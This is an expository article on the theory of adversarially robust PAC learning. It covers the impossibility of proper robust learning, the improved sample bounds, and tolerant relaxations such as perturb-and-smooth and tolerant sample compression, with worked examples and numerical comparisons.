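# Tolerant and probabilistic relaxations of worst-case robust learning

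## Worst-case robust learning and why it is hard

Adversarially robust learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies how to learn, from examples, a classifier that stays correct when an adversary slightly alters its inputs. It grew out of the finding, in about 2013, that image classifiers with high accuracy often change their answer after a change to the pixels that a person would not notice. The strictest version of the goal is worst-case robustness, which requires the classifier to label correctly every altered input within the adversary's reach. For some very simple classes of classifiers, no learner that always outputs a classifier from the class can achieve this. Until August 2026, the best general guarantee required a number of examples that could grow exponentially with the complexity of the class. Since the early 2020s, several groups have proposed weaker goals that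 keep part of the protection and are less demanding for the learner.

### Learning without an adversary

The usual setting is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. An unknown distribution D produces pairs (x, y) of an input and a label, 0 or 1. The learner receives a training sample of m independent pairs and outputs a classifier. Learning succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of this classifier exceeds the lowest error rate in a hypothesis class H, a fixed set of classifiers, by at most ε. The sample complexity is the smallest m that guarantees this for every D. In the realizable case, some classifier in H has an error rate of zero on D; the agnostic case does not assume this.

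For example, H could be the set of thresholds on a line. For each number t, it contains the classifier that gives label 1 to every x ≥ t and label 0 to every x < t. The standard measure of the complexity of H is its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension d, the size of the largest set of points that H shatters, meaning that H can label the points in every possible way. Thresholds shatter any single point but no pair a < b, because no threshold gives 1 to a and 0 to b, so d = 1.

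Empirical risk minimization (ERM) outputs the hypothesis with the smallest average loss on the sample. Suppose the sample has label 0 at 2 and 3 and label 1 at 7 and 9. Every threshold above 3 and up to 7 classifies it correctly, and ERM may return any of them. The returned threshold can have an error rate above ε only if no example falls in a stretch of probability ε directly to the left or right of the true threshold, which has probability at most 2e^(−εm). With ε = δ = 0.05, 74 examples are therefore enough. For a general class, ERM needs on the order of d/ε examples in the realizable case and d/ε² in the agnostic case, up to logarithmic factors.

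ERM works because, on a large enough sample, the average loss of every hypothesis in H is simultaneously close to its expected loss. The VC dimension of the loss class controls this uniform convergence. The loss class contains, for each h in H, the function that maps a labelled example (x, y) to the loss of h on that example. For the ordinary error, the loss class has the same VC dimension as H because the labels only flip some of the 0s and 1s, but the two dimensions can differ when an adversary perturbs x.

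### The robust loss

The adversary may replace an input x with any point in the perturbation set U(x), which is often the ball of radius r around x. The robust loss of h at (x, y) is 1 if h gives some point of U(x) a label other than y, and 0 otherwise. The robust risk R_U(h) is the expected robust loss over D, and "realizable" now means that some hypothesis in H has robust risk zero. Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) chooses the hypothesis in H with the smallest average robust loss on the sample. Adversarial training, the standard defence for neural networks, is in effect an approximate form of RERM.

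RERM is a proper learner, meaning it always outputs a member of H. An improper learner may output a classifier outside H, such as a majority vote over several members of H. The distinction matters little in ordinary PAC learning, because ERM is proper and close to optimal.

Thresholds remain easy to learn under the robust loss. Let r = 1. The adversary's best strategy is to shift a point with label 1 left by 1 and a point with label 0 right by 1. The robust loss of a threshold at (x, 1) therefore equals its ordinary loss at (x − 1, 1), and its robust loss at (x, 0) equals its ordinary loss at (x + 1, 0). RERM is then ERM on the shifted sample, the loss class still has VC dimension 1, and the same 74 examples suffice. On the sample above, RERM returns a threshold greater than 4 and at most 6. Only the realizability condition is stricter than before, because points with different labels must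 be more than 2r apart.

### A class that no proper learner can learn

Other classes can be harder to learn robustly than thresholds. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, were motivated by the observation that a trained network's robust error can be far higher on new data than on the training data, even when its ordinary errors on the two agree. They proved that there is a class of VC dimension 1, with balls as perturbation sets, that no proper learner can learn robustly, even in the realizable case.

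Their construction is easiest to follow with n = 3 training points x₁, x₂ and x₃, all with label 1, which lie so far apart that their balls do not overlap. Each subset Z of the three points gets its own hypothesis. That hypothesis gives label 1 everywhere except at one spot inside the ball of each point in Z, and no two hypotheses share a spot. With spots a₁ to a₄ around x₁, b₁ to b₄ around x₂ and c₁ to c₄ around x₃, the eight hypotheses are these:

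| Subset Z | Error near x₁ | Error near x₂ | Error near x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | none | none | none |
| x₁ | a₁ | none | none |
| x₂ | none | b₁ | none |
| x₃ | none | none | c₁ |
| x₁, x₂ | a₂ | b₂ | none |
| x₁, x₃ | a₃ | none | c₂ |
| x₂, x₃ | none | b₃ | c₃ |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | a₄ | b₄ | c₄ |

The VC dimension of this class is 1. To shatter two points, H would have to produce all four pairs of labels on them. If both points are spots of one hypothesis, such as a₂ and b₂, every hypothesis gives them the same label. If they are spots of different hypotheses, such as a₁ and b₂, no hypothesis labels both 0. Every hypothesis labels a point that is not a spot 1, so such a point cannot be in a shattered pair.

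The loss class, however, shatters the three examples (x₁, 1), (x₂, 1) and (x₃, 1). Each hypothesis has robust loss 1 at exactly the points of its own subset Z, and every subset occurs in the table, so the robust losses on these examples take all eight patterns. The same construction with n points gives a loss class of VC dimension at least n, while the VC dimension of H stays at 1. Uniform convergence, the usual justification for RERM, therefore no longer applies.

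A large loss class does not by itself rule out proper learning, so the impossibility proof needs a second step. Suppose the class keeps only the three hypotheses that err near exactly one of the points x₁, x₂ and x₃, and let hᵢ be the one that errs near xᵢ. Let D be uniform on two of the three points. The hypothesis that errs near the absent point has robust risk zero, so the problem is realizable. Suppose the learner sees one example, x₁. It can discard h₁, but it cannot tell whether h₂ or h₃ is correct, because the other point in the support could be either x₂ or x₃. If the support is chosen at random, the learner picks the wrong hypothesis half of the time and then has robust risk 1/2, so its average robust risk is 1/4.

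Montasser and colleagues run this argument with 3m points, hypotheses that err near exactly m of them, and distributions uniform on 2m of them. A learner that has seen m examples has missed at least half of the support. The hypothesis it picks must err near m of the points, and each unseen point belongs to the support with probability at least 1/2. The average robust risk is again at least 1/4, so for some choice of support, the risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

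For a fixed m, a learner could eventually identify the support from a larger sample. The final class therefore combines one such block for every m, with the blocks placed far apart. Each hypothesis assigns label 0 to the training points of every block but its own, so a learner gains nothing by choosing a hypothesis from another block. The VC dimension remains 1. For any sample size, a proper learner fails on some block, so the proper sample complexity is infinite.

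An improper learner can easily avoid this problem by outputting the majority vote of h₁, h₂ and h₃, which is not in H. Each spot belongs to only one hypothesis, so the vote gives label 1 everywhere and has no robust error.

It is less clear how far the theorem applies in practice. Its hypotheses err at isolated points, which is unusual for a decision rule, and in 2019 Montasser and colleagues left open whether neural network classes of practical interest show the same gap. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that RERM-style proper learning works, even in the agnostic case, when both H and its margin class have finite VC dimension. For each h in H, the margin class contains the set of inputs whose perturbation sets receive both labels from h. For thresholds, these sets are intervals of length 2r, with VC dimension 2. In the counterexample, the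 margin sets pick out every subset of the training points, and their VC dimension is as large as that of the loss class.

### The general upper bound of 2019

If the learner may leave H, finite VC dimension is enough. For every class and every choice of U, Montasser and colleagues gave an improper learner that succeeds in the realizable case with a sample of order

(d·d′/ε) · log(d·d′/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε.

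Here d′ is the dual VC dimension, which exchanges the roles of inputs and hypotheses. Each input x defines a function that maps a hypothesis h to h(x), and d′ is the VC dimension of the set of these functions.

The proof uses sample compression. In a compression scheme, a fixed procedure can rebuild the learner's output from a few of the training examples. Suppose k of the m examples suffice, and the rebuilt classifier has zero robust loss on the entire sample. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its robust risk is at most (k ln m + ln(1/δ))/(m − k), whatever the VC dimension of the loss class. This holds because the procedure can produce at most m^k different classifiers, and the remaining m − k examples act as a fresh test set for each.

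To obtain such a scheme, the learner first runs RERM on every subset of roughly d training examples, which yields a finite pool of hypotheses. It then adds all perturbations of all training points to the sample. There may be infinitely many of these, but the pool produces only finitely many patterns of right and wrong answers on them, so one representative per pattern is enough. The learner then runs boosting, which builds a strong vote out of weak classifiers by reweighting the examples in each round. This produces a list of hypotheses from the pool such that, at each representative and hence at each perturbation, at least 5/9 of the list is right. A random draw of order d′ hypotheses from the list preserves the majority everywhere. Each hypothesis depends on order d examples, so order d·d′ examples are enough to reconstruct the vote.

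The exponential comes from the number of voters, because d′ can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. For example, let the inputs be all strings of seven bits and let H consist of seven hypotheses, the i-th of which returns the i-th bit. Shattering three points would take eight hypotheses, so d = 2. Yet every pattern of seven bits occurs among the inputs, so d′ = 7 = 2³ − 1. For many familiar classes, d′ is much smaller than this maximum. It is of order d for linear separators and equals 1 for thresholds. Over all classes, though, the 2019 bound was exponential in d, and so was its agnostic counterpart, which has 1/ε² in place of 1/ε and additional logarithmic factors.

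### The improvement of 2026

Montasser and colleagues asked in 2019 whether the exponential dependence could be replaced by a linear one, and suggested bagging, which trains the same rule on many random subsamples and takes a majority vote. Two independent preprints have now used bagging to show that it can. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) proves that a majority vote over RERMs on random resamples needs only order (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable case. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) obtains the same rate by another argument and adds the agnostic rate (d + log(1/δ))/ε². Both rates hold for every U and match the lower bounds for ordinary PAC learning, so in this distribution-free sense worst-case robustness does not increase the order of the number of examples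 needed.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner for the realizable case runs RERM on all 2^m subsets of the sample and takes the majority vote at each input. In their short proof, q is the number of the m examples on which the vote makes a robust error when that example is left out of the sample. For each such example i, they fix a witness zᵢ in U(xᵢ) at which that vote is wrong.

1. At least half of the subsets that omit example i give a hypothesis that errs at zᵢ. These make up at least a quarter of all subsets. By averaging, at least 1/16 of all subsets give hypotheses that err at q/5 or more of the witnesses.
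2. The q witnesses are fixed points, so the VC dimension of H itself limits the number M of error patterns on them. By Sauer's lemma, the standard bound on the number of labellings that a class can produce, M is at most (eq/d)^d when q ≥ d. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must then arise from at least 2^m/(16M) subsets.
3. RERM is robustly correct on every example that it trains on. All subsets behind that pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do so.

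Comparing the two counts gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16M. This inequality fails when q exceeds 60d, so the vote errs on at most 60d of the m omitted examples, an average error of at most 60d/m. A further vote over initial segments of the sample turns this average bound into one that holds with high probability.

In the counterexample, each hypothesis errs at a different point, so an adversary can always fool a single RERM, but a vote succeeds because no one point fools many hypotheses at once. Montasser expresses this as a change in the order of averaging and taking the worst case. The error need not shrink if the worst perturbation is chosen separately for each sample before averaging, but it shrinks at a rate of roughly d/m if the error of each perturbation is averaged over samples before the worst one is chosen.

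These results do not remove the impossibility for proper learners. They also move part of the exponential growth from the number of examples to the amount of computation. Montasser's learner calls RERM on the order of d′ + log(1/δ) times. He proved that for some classes with d′ = 2^(d+1) − 1, a learner that accesses H only through fewer than d′ such calls has robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it receives. Hanneke and Shaeiri also show that a proper learner can imitate the majority vote in classes with a finite projection number k, the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of hypotheses, some member of H agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a 1/k fraction of them differ from that majority. Thresholds have k = 2, because the majority vote of several thresholds is the threshold at their median. In the counterexample's class, k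 is infinite.

Most of the work on relaxations predates these bounds. In February 2025, *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) still gave the exponential sample size as a main reason to relax the problem. That reason no longer holds, but a relaxation can still offer a proper learner, or at least a simple one that calls RERM once and doesn't need a large vote.

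The linear dependence on d is also a guarantee for the worst-case U. Finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning, and *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022) starts from this gap. For example, if H contains all functions and U(x) is the entire input space, d is infinite, but only the two constant classifiers can be robust, and in the realizable case one example is enough to determine which is correct.

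### Finitely many perturbations

If each U(x) contains at most k points, with k ≥ 2, then for every class of finite VC dimension d, the VC dimension of the robust loss class is at most of order d log k. This bound restores uniform convergence, and with it proper learning.

The argument is a count. Suppose that the loss class shatters m labelled examples. Together they have at most km perturbations, and by Sauer's lemma H can label km points in at most (ekm/d)^d ways. Once the labels of all perturbations are fixed, so are the m robust losses. Shattering requires 2^m different patterns of losses, hence

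2^m ≤ (ekm/d)^d, that is, m/d ≤ log₂(ek) + log₂(m/d).

The last term grows much more slowly than the left side, and the inequality forces m below 3d log₂(ek). (If km < d, the claim is immediate.)

For this lemma, *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) treated the j-th perturbation of every input as a separate class and multiplied the k counts, which gives a factor of k log k. That product allows a different hypothesis for each j, although the same h must be used for all of them. Ashtiani and colleagues credit the sharper factor log k to the 2022 version of the work. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) uses the same count as above with the cruder bound (km)^d and gets d log(dk).

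RERM is then a proper learner that needs on the order of (d log k + log(1/δ))/ε² examples in the agnostic case, up to logarithmic factors. The factor log k reflects how large the VC dimension of the loss class can be. In the construction with n points, each ball contains 2^(n−1) spots, so a perturbation set that consists of x and its spots has k = 2^(n−1) + 1 elements, and the loss class has VC dimension n, which is about log₂ k. Montasser and colleagues concluded that a proper learner sometimes needs a number of examples that grows with log k, whereas an improper learner can succeed with a number that does not depend on k.

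For a ball in Euclidean space, k is infinite, so the lemma is not directly useful. It becomes useful when a finite set of well-chosen points can represent the ball. Worst-case robustness rules this out, because a hypothesis may be correct at all the chosen points and still err somewhere between them.

### Two ways to relax the problem

Worst-case robust learning requires R_U(ĥ) ≤ inf_{h∈H} R_U(h) + ε, where ĥ is the learner's output. We can weaken this requirement by relaxing only the right-hand side or by relaxing the loss on both sides.

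Weakening the benchmark leads to tolerant learning. The adversary keeps the set U(x), but the competing hypotheses must withstand a larger reference set V(x) that contains U(x):

R_U(ĥ) ≤ inf R_V(h) + ε.

Weakening the loss leads to probabilistic robustness. A distribution μₓ over U(x) takes the place of the adversary, and an input counts as an error only if h mislabels more than a fraction ρ of its random perturbations. With R_ρ(h) for the probability that this happens at a random (x, y), the requirement is

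R_ρ(ĥ) ≤ inf R_ρ(h) + ε.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) expresses the same loss as a ρ-essential supremum, the largest loss left after setting aside a fraction ρ of the perturbations. When μₓ is uniform on a ball, the isolated spots of the counterexample have probability zero, so every hypothesis in the three-point table has probabilistic loss zero on all three training points.

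## Tolerant learning by random perturbation and majority vote

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2023) defines tolerant learning for inputs from a metric space, a set with a distance between its points. The perturbation set U(x) is the ball of radius r around x, and the reference set V(x) is the ball of radius (1+γ)r, where γ > 0 is the tolerance. The learner's robust risk at radius r may exceed the best robust risk in H at radius (1+γ)r by at most ε. With r = 10 and γ = 0.1, for example, the learner must withstand perturbations of size up to 10 almost as well as the best hypothesis withstands perturbations of size up to 11. The sample size may grow as γ shrinks but may not depend on r. The problem is tolerantly realizable if some hypothesis in H has R_V(h) = 0.

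They made the change because users rarely know the right radius. Someone may be sure that a small change to an image should not alter its label, yet have no grounds for choosing r = 10 over r = 10.5. The strict definition still requires the learner to come within ε of the best result for the chosen r, even though that choice is somewhat arbitrary. The relaxation needs a distance, because the arbitrary sets U(x) of the 2019 theory have no size that could grow by 10%. Besides differences in pixel values, a suitable metric can measure how far an image has rotated or shifted, or how far it has moved in some feature space.

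In 2025, Ashtiani and colleagues added a second motivation from smoothed analysis, which studies worst-case inputs after a small random disturbance. Suppose the adversary picks a point in U(x), and random noise then moves it by up to γr, to somewhere in V(x). They equate learning against an adversary whose choices are perturbed in this way with tolerant learning.

### Origin in certification

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* first used the second, larger radius in 2020, for a different task. A certifier must estimate the robust risk of a fixed classifier h to within ε, and can only query h for labels. About 1/ε² random inputs are enough to estimate the average over D. The hard part is deciding, for each input x, whether h assigns both labels within U(x).

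Suppose h is a half-plane, which assigns the label 1 to points on one side of a line and 0 to points on the other. If U(x) is a square, the labels of x and the four corners are enough for the certifier, because any line that cuts the square separates some corner from another. If U(x) is a disc, no finite number of queries is enough, because a line can always cut off a sliver of the disc that contains none of the queried points.

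Tolerance solves this problem by accepting any answer between R_U(h) − ε and R_V(h) + ε. The certifier queries the corners of a regular polygon that contains the disc of radius r and lies inside the disc of radius (1+γ)r. If all corners have the same label, the whole polygon has that label, and so does the inner disc. If two corners have different labels, both labels occur in the outer disc. The polygon needs 8 corners for γ = 0.1 and 23 for γ = 0.01, and the number of queries per input is of order 1/√γ.

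Tolerance does not help with every class. One example is the class of classifiers on the plane that give label 1 to a single point and 0 to all others. This class has VC dimension 1, but a certifier with finitely many queries will almost never hit the point, so it cannot tell whether the point lies inside U(x) or outside V(x). A learner has more freedom than a certifier because it can change its classifier before outputting it, and a majority vote over a small neighbourhood erases an isolated point.

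### The perturb-and-smooth learner

The first learner of Ashtiani and colleagues uses this freedom. It has three steps:

1. For each training example (xᵢ, yᵢ), draw one random point xᵢ′ from the enlarged ball V(xᵢ), and give it the label yᵢ.
2. Run an ordinary learner for H, such as ERM, on the new sample. Call its output ĥ.
3. Output the smoothed classifier h̄. At each input z, it returns the majority of the labels that ĥ gives in the ball W(z) of radius γr around z.

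Practitioners had long used both random perturbation and majority votes. Developers of handwriting recognition trained on randomly distorted examples as early as 1996, and randomized smoothing, which certifies individual predictions, takes a vote over random points near the input. Ashtiani and colleagues gave what they believe is the first PAC guarantee for any algorithm of this kind.

In the counterexample to proper learning, ERM may return a hypothesis with isolated errors near the training points, but the majority vote removes these errors. Since h̄ need not belong to H, the learner is improper.

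### The volume-ratio lemma

The ordinary learner in step 2 controls only the average error of ĥ over random points, but the guarantee must cover the worst point of U(x). A comparison of volumes connects the two. Let p be the dimension of the input space (d is already the VC dimension), and suppose for now that this space is Euclidean.

Take any z in U(x). Its distance from x is at most r, so the small ball W(z), of radius γr, lies entirely inside V(x), of radius (1+γ)r. The radius of V(x) is 1 + 1/γ times that of W(z), so its volume is (1+1/γ)^p times as large. Let Σ(x) be the fraction of V(x) that ĥ mislabels. In the worst case, all these errors lie inside W(z), and they then fill at most a fraction (1+1/γ)^p · Σ(x) of it. Define

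β = (1/3) · (1+1/γ)^(−p).

If Σ(x) ≤ β, at most a third of W(z) has the wrong label, so the majority vote at z is correct. The same bound holds for every z in U(x), so h̄ is correct on all of U(x).

On a line with r = 1 and γ = 0.1, V(x) has length 2.2, every W(z) has length 0.2, and β = 1/33. If the errors of ĥ in V(x) have a total length of at most 2.2/33 ≈ 0.067, they cannot fill more than a third of any W(z). Without the enlargement, this argument would fail at the edge of U(x), because part of W(z) would lie outside the region from which the learner draws its random points, and nothing would limit the errors of ĥ there.

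### From average error to robust error

The proof of the guarantee now takes four steps. It assumes that the problem is tolerantly realizable.

1. The pairs (xᵢ′, yᵢ) are independent draws from a new distribution D′, which first draws (x, y) from D and then a random point of V(x). Some hypothesis in H labels all of V(x) correctly for almost every x, so its ordinary error under D′ is zero. With order (d + log(1/δ))/ε₀ examples, a good ordinary learner therefore returns a ĥ whose error under D′ is at most ε₀, with probability at least 1 − δ.
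2. The error of ĥ under D′ is the average of Σ(x) over D. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average at most ε₀ exceeds β with probability at most ε₀/β.
3. For every other input, Σ(x) ≤ β, and by the lemma h̄ is correct on all of U(x). Hence R_U(h̄) ≤ ε₀/β.
4. Choosing ε₀ = βε makes the robust risk at most ε.

Since 1/β = 3(1+1/γ)^p, the learner needs on the order of

((d + log(1/δ))/ε) · (1+1/γ)^p

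examples. In the one-dimensional case with γ = 0.1, a robust risk of 5% requires an ordinary error of at most 0.05/33, or about 0.15%.

Step 2 is also why the result covers only the realizable case. Suppose the best hypothesis has R_V(h) = 1%. The ordinary learner can then guarantee only an error of about 1% under D′, and dividing by β = 1/33 gives a bound of 33% on the robust risk. Tolerant learning in the agnostic case would require a bound of 1% + ε.

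Training is fast if the ordinary learner is fast, because it requires only one random draw per example and one call to that learner, with no search for the worst perturbation. Prediction takes more computation because the exact vote involves infinitely many points, but a vote over a random sample from W(z) can replace it. When at most a third of W(z) has the wrong label, Hoeffding's inequality shows that a vote over 83 random points is wrong with probability at most 1%.

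### Other metric spaces

A non-Euclidean space may have no volume with the properties that the lemma uses, so Ashtiani and colleagues measure the size of a space by its doubling dimension. This is log₂ M, where M is the smallest number such that every ball can be covered by at most M balls of half its radius. The line has doubling dimension 1, because two intervals of half the length cover an interval. Covering a disc takes seven discs of half its radius, so the plane has doubling dimension log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8. For Euclidean spaces in general, the doubling dimension is proportional to the ordinary dimension.

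Every complete metric space of doubling dimension p has a substitute for volume, called a doubling measure. When the radius of a ball doubles, this measure grows by at most a constant factor C, and C is at most 2^(cp) for a universal constant c. V(x) lies inside the ball around z whose radius is 2(1+1/γ) times that of W(z). For γ = 0.1 this factor is 22, which is less than 2⁵ = 32, so five doublings are enough and the measure of V(x) is at most C⁵ times that of W(z). On the line, where C = 2, this bound is 32, while the exact ratio is 11.

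In general, the ratio is at most (1+1/γ)^(ζp), where ζ depends on the family of spaces and on an upper bound on γ. The rest of the proof does not change, as long as the learner can sample from the doubling measure. In Euclidean space, ordinary volume gives the exponent p with no extra constant.

### Thresholds without tolerance

An example from Ashtiani and colleagues, mirrored here to match the thresholds used earlier, shows why perturb-and-smooth needs the enlarged balls. Let the balls be open with radius r = 1, and let D put probability 1/2 on each of x = −1 with label 0 and x = 1 with label 1. The two perturbation sets are the intervals (−2, 0) and (0, 2). The threshold at 0 has robust risk zero. Every other threshold between −2 and 2 mislabels part of one interval, so it has robust risk 1/2.

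Without tolerance, the learner draws its random points from these same intervals. Let a be the largest point it receives with label 0, and b the smallest with label 1. All thresholds above a and up to b fit the sample, and a rule that picks b, or the midpoint between a and b, selects exactly 0 with probability zero. More examples bring the threshold closer to 0 but never onto it, so the robust risk stays at 1/2 however large the sample is. Smoothing doesn't help, because taking a majority vote over an interval around each input leaves the threshold unchanged.

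The method causes the failure, since RERM can solve the same problem. RERM returns the threshold at 0 once the sample contains both inputs, and six examples include both with probability above 0.95.

Now suppose the enlarged balls have radius 1 and γ = 0.1, so the adversary's radius is 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91. The learner still draws its points from (−2, 0) and (0, 2), but every threshold between −1/11 and 1/11 now has robust risk zero at the smaller radius. The learner succeeds if at least one random point lands within 1/11 of zero on each side. Each example produces such a point on a given side with probability 1/44, so the learner fails with probability at most 2(1 − 1/44)^m, which falls below 0.05 at m = 161. For γ = 0.01, the interval of zero-risk thresholds is about nine times narrower, and the corresponding bound falls below 0.05 at m = 1,489.

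If the adversary's radius instead stays at 1 and the tolerance is added to it, the enlarged balls have radius 1.1 and overlap around 0. Every threshold then has R_V(h) ≥ 1/2, and the learner only has to achieve a robust risk of 1/2 + ε. Tolerance therefore changes the definition of success so that the learner no longer has to find an exact threshold, but it does not enable the learner to solve the original problem.

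### Why high dimensions are costly

The factor (1+1/γ)^p is modest on a line but very large in high dimensions, and it is not just the result of a loose proof. Let D always return the same input x with label 1. Let H contain the classifier that labels every point 1 and, for each ball of radius γr, the classifier that labels points inside the ball 0 and points outside it 1. This class has VC dimension at most p + 1.

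Fix one such ball inside V(x), with its centre in U(x). A random point of V(x) falls into it with probability (1+1/γ)^(−p). For γ ≤ 1, a sample of at most (1+1/γ)^p random points misses the ball with probability about 1/4 or more. ERM may then return the classifier that errs on the ball, in which case the majority vote is also wrong at the ball's centre. A particular ordinary learner might return the constant classifier and succeed, but a guarantee that holds for every ordinary learner must include the exponential factor.

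RERM on the enlarged balls would reject the bad classifier after a single example because it accounts for all of V(x). The compression learner described next and the simpler learner that Ashtiani and colleagues proposed in 2025 both rely on such robustly trained hypotheses.

### Tolerant sample compression

The second learner of 2023 needs a sample size only linear in p. Like the general upper bound of 2019, it uses a compression scheme, but with a weaker requirement. Whenever some hypothesis in H has zero robust loss on the sample for the larger sets V, the rebuilt classifier must have zero robust loss on the sample only for the smaller sets U. The generalization bound for compression still applies because it only involves the loss of the rebuilt classifier.

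The plan is to build a majority vote g that errs on at most a fraction β of every enlarged ball in the sample. By the volume-ratio lemma, smoothing g then leaves no error at all on the inner balls. Ashtiani and colleagues construct the vote as follows:

1. Let Q be the distribution that picks one of the m training inputs at random and then a random point in its enlarged ball. Each ball carries 1/m of the probability, so it is enough that g has error at most β/m under Q.
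2. The learner replaces Q by a large finite set of points and runs boosting on it. In each round, boosting asks for a hypothesis with weighted error at most 1/3. For any weights, there are order d of the points such that every hypothesis in H that labels them correctly has this property.
3. Each of these points lies in the enlarged ball of some training example. The scheme stores those training examples instead of the points. RERM for the sets V on the stored examples yields a hypothesis that is correct on their entire enlarged balls, and hence at the chosen points.
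4. After T rounds, the majority vote errs on at most a fraction e^(−T/18) of the finite set. With T = 18 ln(2m/β), this is β/(2m). The remaining β/(2m) allows for the difference between the finite set and Q.
5. The scheme smooths the vote over balls of radius γr.

The number of rounds T now depends on the exponentially small β only through its logarithm. For m = 100,000, γ = 0.1 and p = 10, β is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹, but T is 672. Doubling the dimension to p = 20 adds 431 rounds, whereas the perturb-and-smooth bound grows by a factor of 2.6 × 10¹⁰.

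The scheme stores order d · ln(m/β) training examples. Since ln(1/β) = ln 3 + p · ln(1+1/γ), the sample size in the realizable case is of order

(d · p · ln(1+1/γ) + ln(1/δ))/ε,

up to logarithmic factors. In a general metric space, ζp replaces p.

The dual VC dimension d′ does not appear here, because the vote is allowed to make mistakes. In the 2019 scheme, d′ sets the number of voters needed to keep the majority correct at every perturbation of every training point. The tolerant learner only needs a small average error under the single distribution Q. The ordinary VC dimension is enough for that, both for the stored examples and for the finite set that replaces Q. Smoothing then handles the points where the vote is still wrong.

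### The agnostic case

If no hypothesis has zero loss for the sets V on the whole sample, the learner first selects the largest subset on which some hypothesis has zero loss for V. It then runs boosting on this subset with the robust loss for U, using the realizable tolerant learner with ε = δ = 1/3 as the weak learner. If the best hypothesis fails on 7 of 100 enlarged balls, for example, the final classifier is correct at radius r on the other 93 examples, so it errs on at most 7. Its average loss for U on the sample is therefore no larger than the smallest average loss for V of any hypothesis in H.

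A compression bound for nonzero loss completes the argument and gives the same sample size as before, with 1/ε² in place of 1/ε. The perturb-and-smooth proof multiplies the error of the best hypothesis by 1/β. That factor does not appear here because boosting makes the error small on each selected ball separately.

This construction avoids the exponentially many examples that perturb-and-smooth needs, but it takes much more computation. Perturb-and-smooth uses only one random point per example, whereas the finite set in step 2 has up to order m² · v/β² points, where v is the VC dimension of the class of all T-hypothesis votes. For γ = 0.1 and p = 10, 1/β² alone is about 6 × 10²¹. The construction therefore proves that few examples are enough, but it is not a practical training method in high dimensions.

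### The two bounds in numbers

In Euclidean space, the two sample sizes differ mainly in the factor by which they multiply d/ε. This table gives the factor (1+1/γ)^p for perturb-and-smooth and p · ln(1+1/γ) for compression, without constants and further logarithms:

| Dimension p | Perturb-and-smooth, γ = 1 | Compression, γ = 1 | Perturb-and-smooth, γ = 0.1 | Compression, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
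| 1 | 2 | 0.7 | 11 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 | 121 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 24 |
| 784 | about 10²³⁶ | 543 | about 10⁸¹⁶ | 1,880 |

For p = 10, γ = 0.1, d = 10 and ε = 0.05, the product of d/ε and the factor is about 5 × 10¹² for perturb-and-smooth and 4,800 for compression. The compression bound hides considerable constants, as the 18 in the number of rounds suggests, but they cannot make up a difference of nine orders of magnitude. The last row corresponds to greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Even a tolerance of 100%, which doubles the radius, does not make the perturb-and-smooth bound useful for images.

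### Rounding to a finite set of points

A logarithmic dependence on the tolerance also appears in online learning, where inputs arrive one at a time and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. In *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025) compare the learner's ordinary mistakes with the mistakes that the best hypothesis makes when an adversary may move each input by up to s. Let N be the smallest number of balls of radius s that cover the input space. Over T rounds, their learner's expected number of mistakes exceeds this benchmark by at most √(T · d · ln(eN/d)). Against the usual benchmark, no online learner can succeed, even for thresholds. They also show that for every metric space there is a class for which the bound is tight, so some dependence on the dimension is unavoidable in this setting.

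Covering the input space with N balls of radius γr also gives a short proof of tolerant learnability. Let c(z) be the centre of a ball that contains z. The proof replaces each hypothesis h with the classifier that gives z the label h(c(z)). If z lies in U(x), then c(z) lies in V(x), so the new classifier is correct on all of U(x) whenever h is correct on all of V(x). By Sauer's lemma, H labels the N centres in at most (eN/d)^d ways. RERM therefore chooses among finitely many classifiers, and order (d · ln(eN/d) + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough in the agnostic case.

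This argument requires a bounded input space, and the sample size depends on r. If the space is a ball of radius L, ln N is at most p · ln(1 + 2L/(γr)). With L = 10r, γ = 0.1 and p = 10, this limit is 53, compared with 24 for the factor in the compression bound. The compression bound involves only balls around the same training input, so it does not depend on the size of the whole space.

### Tolerance after the bounds of 2026

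The compression learner's main advantage in 2023 was its linear dependence on d, but this can now be achieved without tolerance. R_U(h) never exceeds R_V(h), so a learner that meets the strict requirement also meets the tolerant one. The rates of Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore hold for tolerant learning too, and they contain neither p nor γ. The compression learner now needs more samples by a factor of about p · ln(1+1/γ).

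Perturb-and-smooth still has a different advantage, which is that it makes only one call to a learner that does not account for the adversary. The new learners call RERM many times, and each call has to account for the worst perturbation. For exact robustness to k perturbations per input, Ashtiani and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro that a reduction to non-robust learning needs at least order log k calls, and that order log² k are enough. With tolerance, one call is enough even though a ball contains infinitely many perturbations, but the required sample size is practical only in low dimensions.

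## Robust training followed by smoothing, and why tolerance alone does not allow proper learning

Perturb-and-smooth is simple but needs exponentially many examples in high dimensions, while the compression learner needs few examples but an enormous amount of computation. In 2025, Ashtiani and colleagues presented tolerant learners that are simple and need few examples. Each calls RERM once and then slightly modifies the resulting hypothesis, so its output may lie outside H. The researchers also proved that, for some classes, every tolerant learner must sometimes output a hypothesis outside H.

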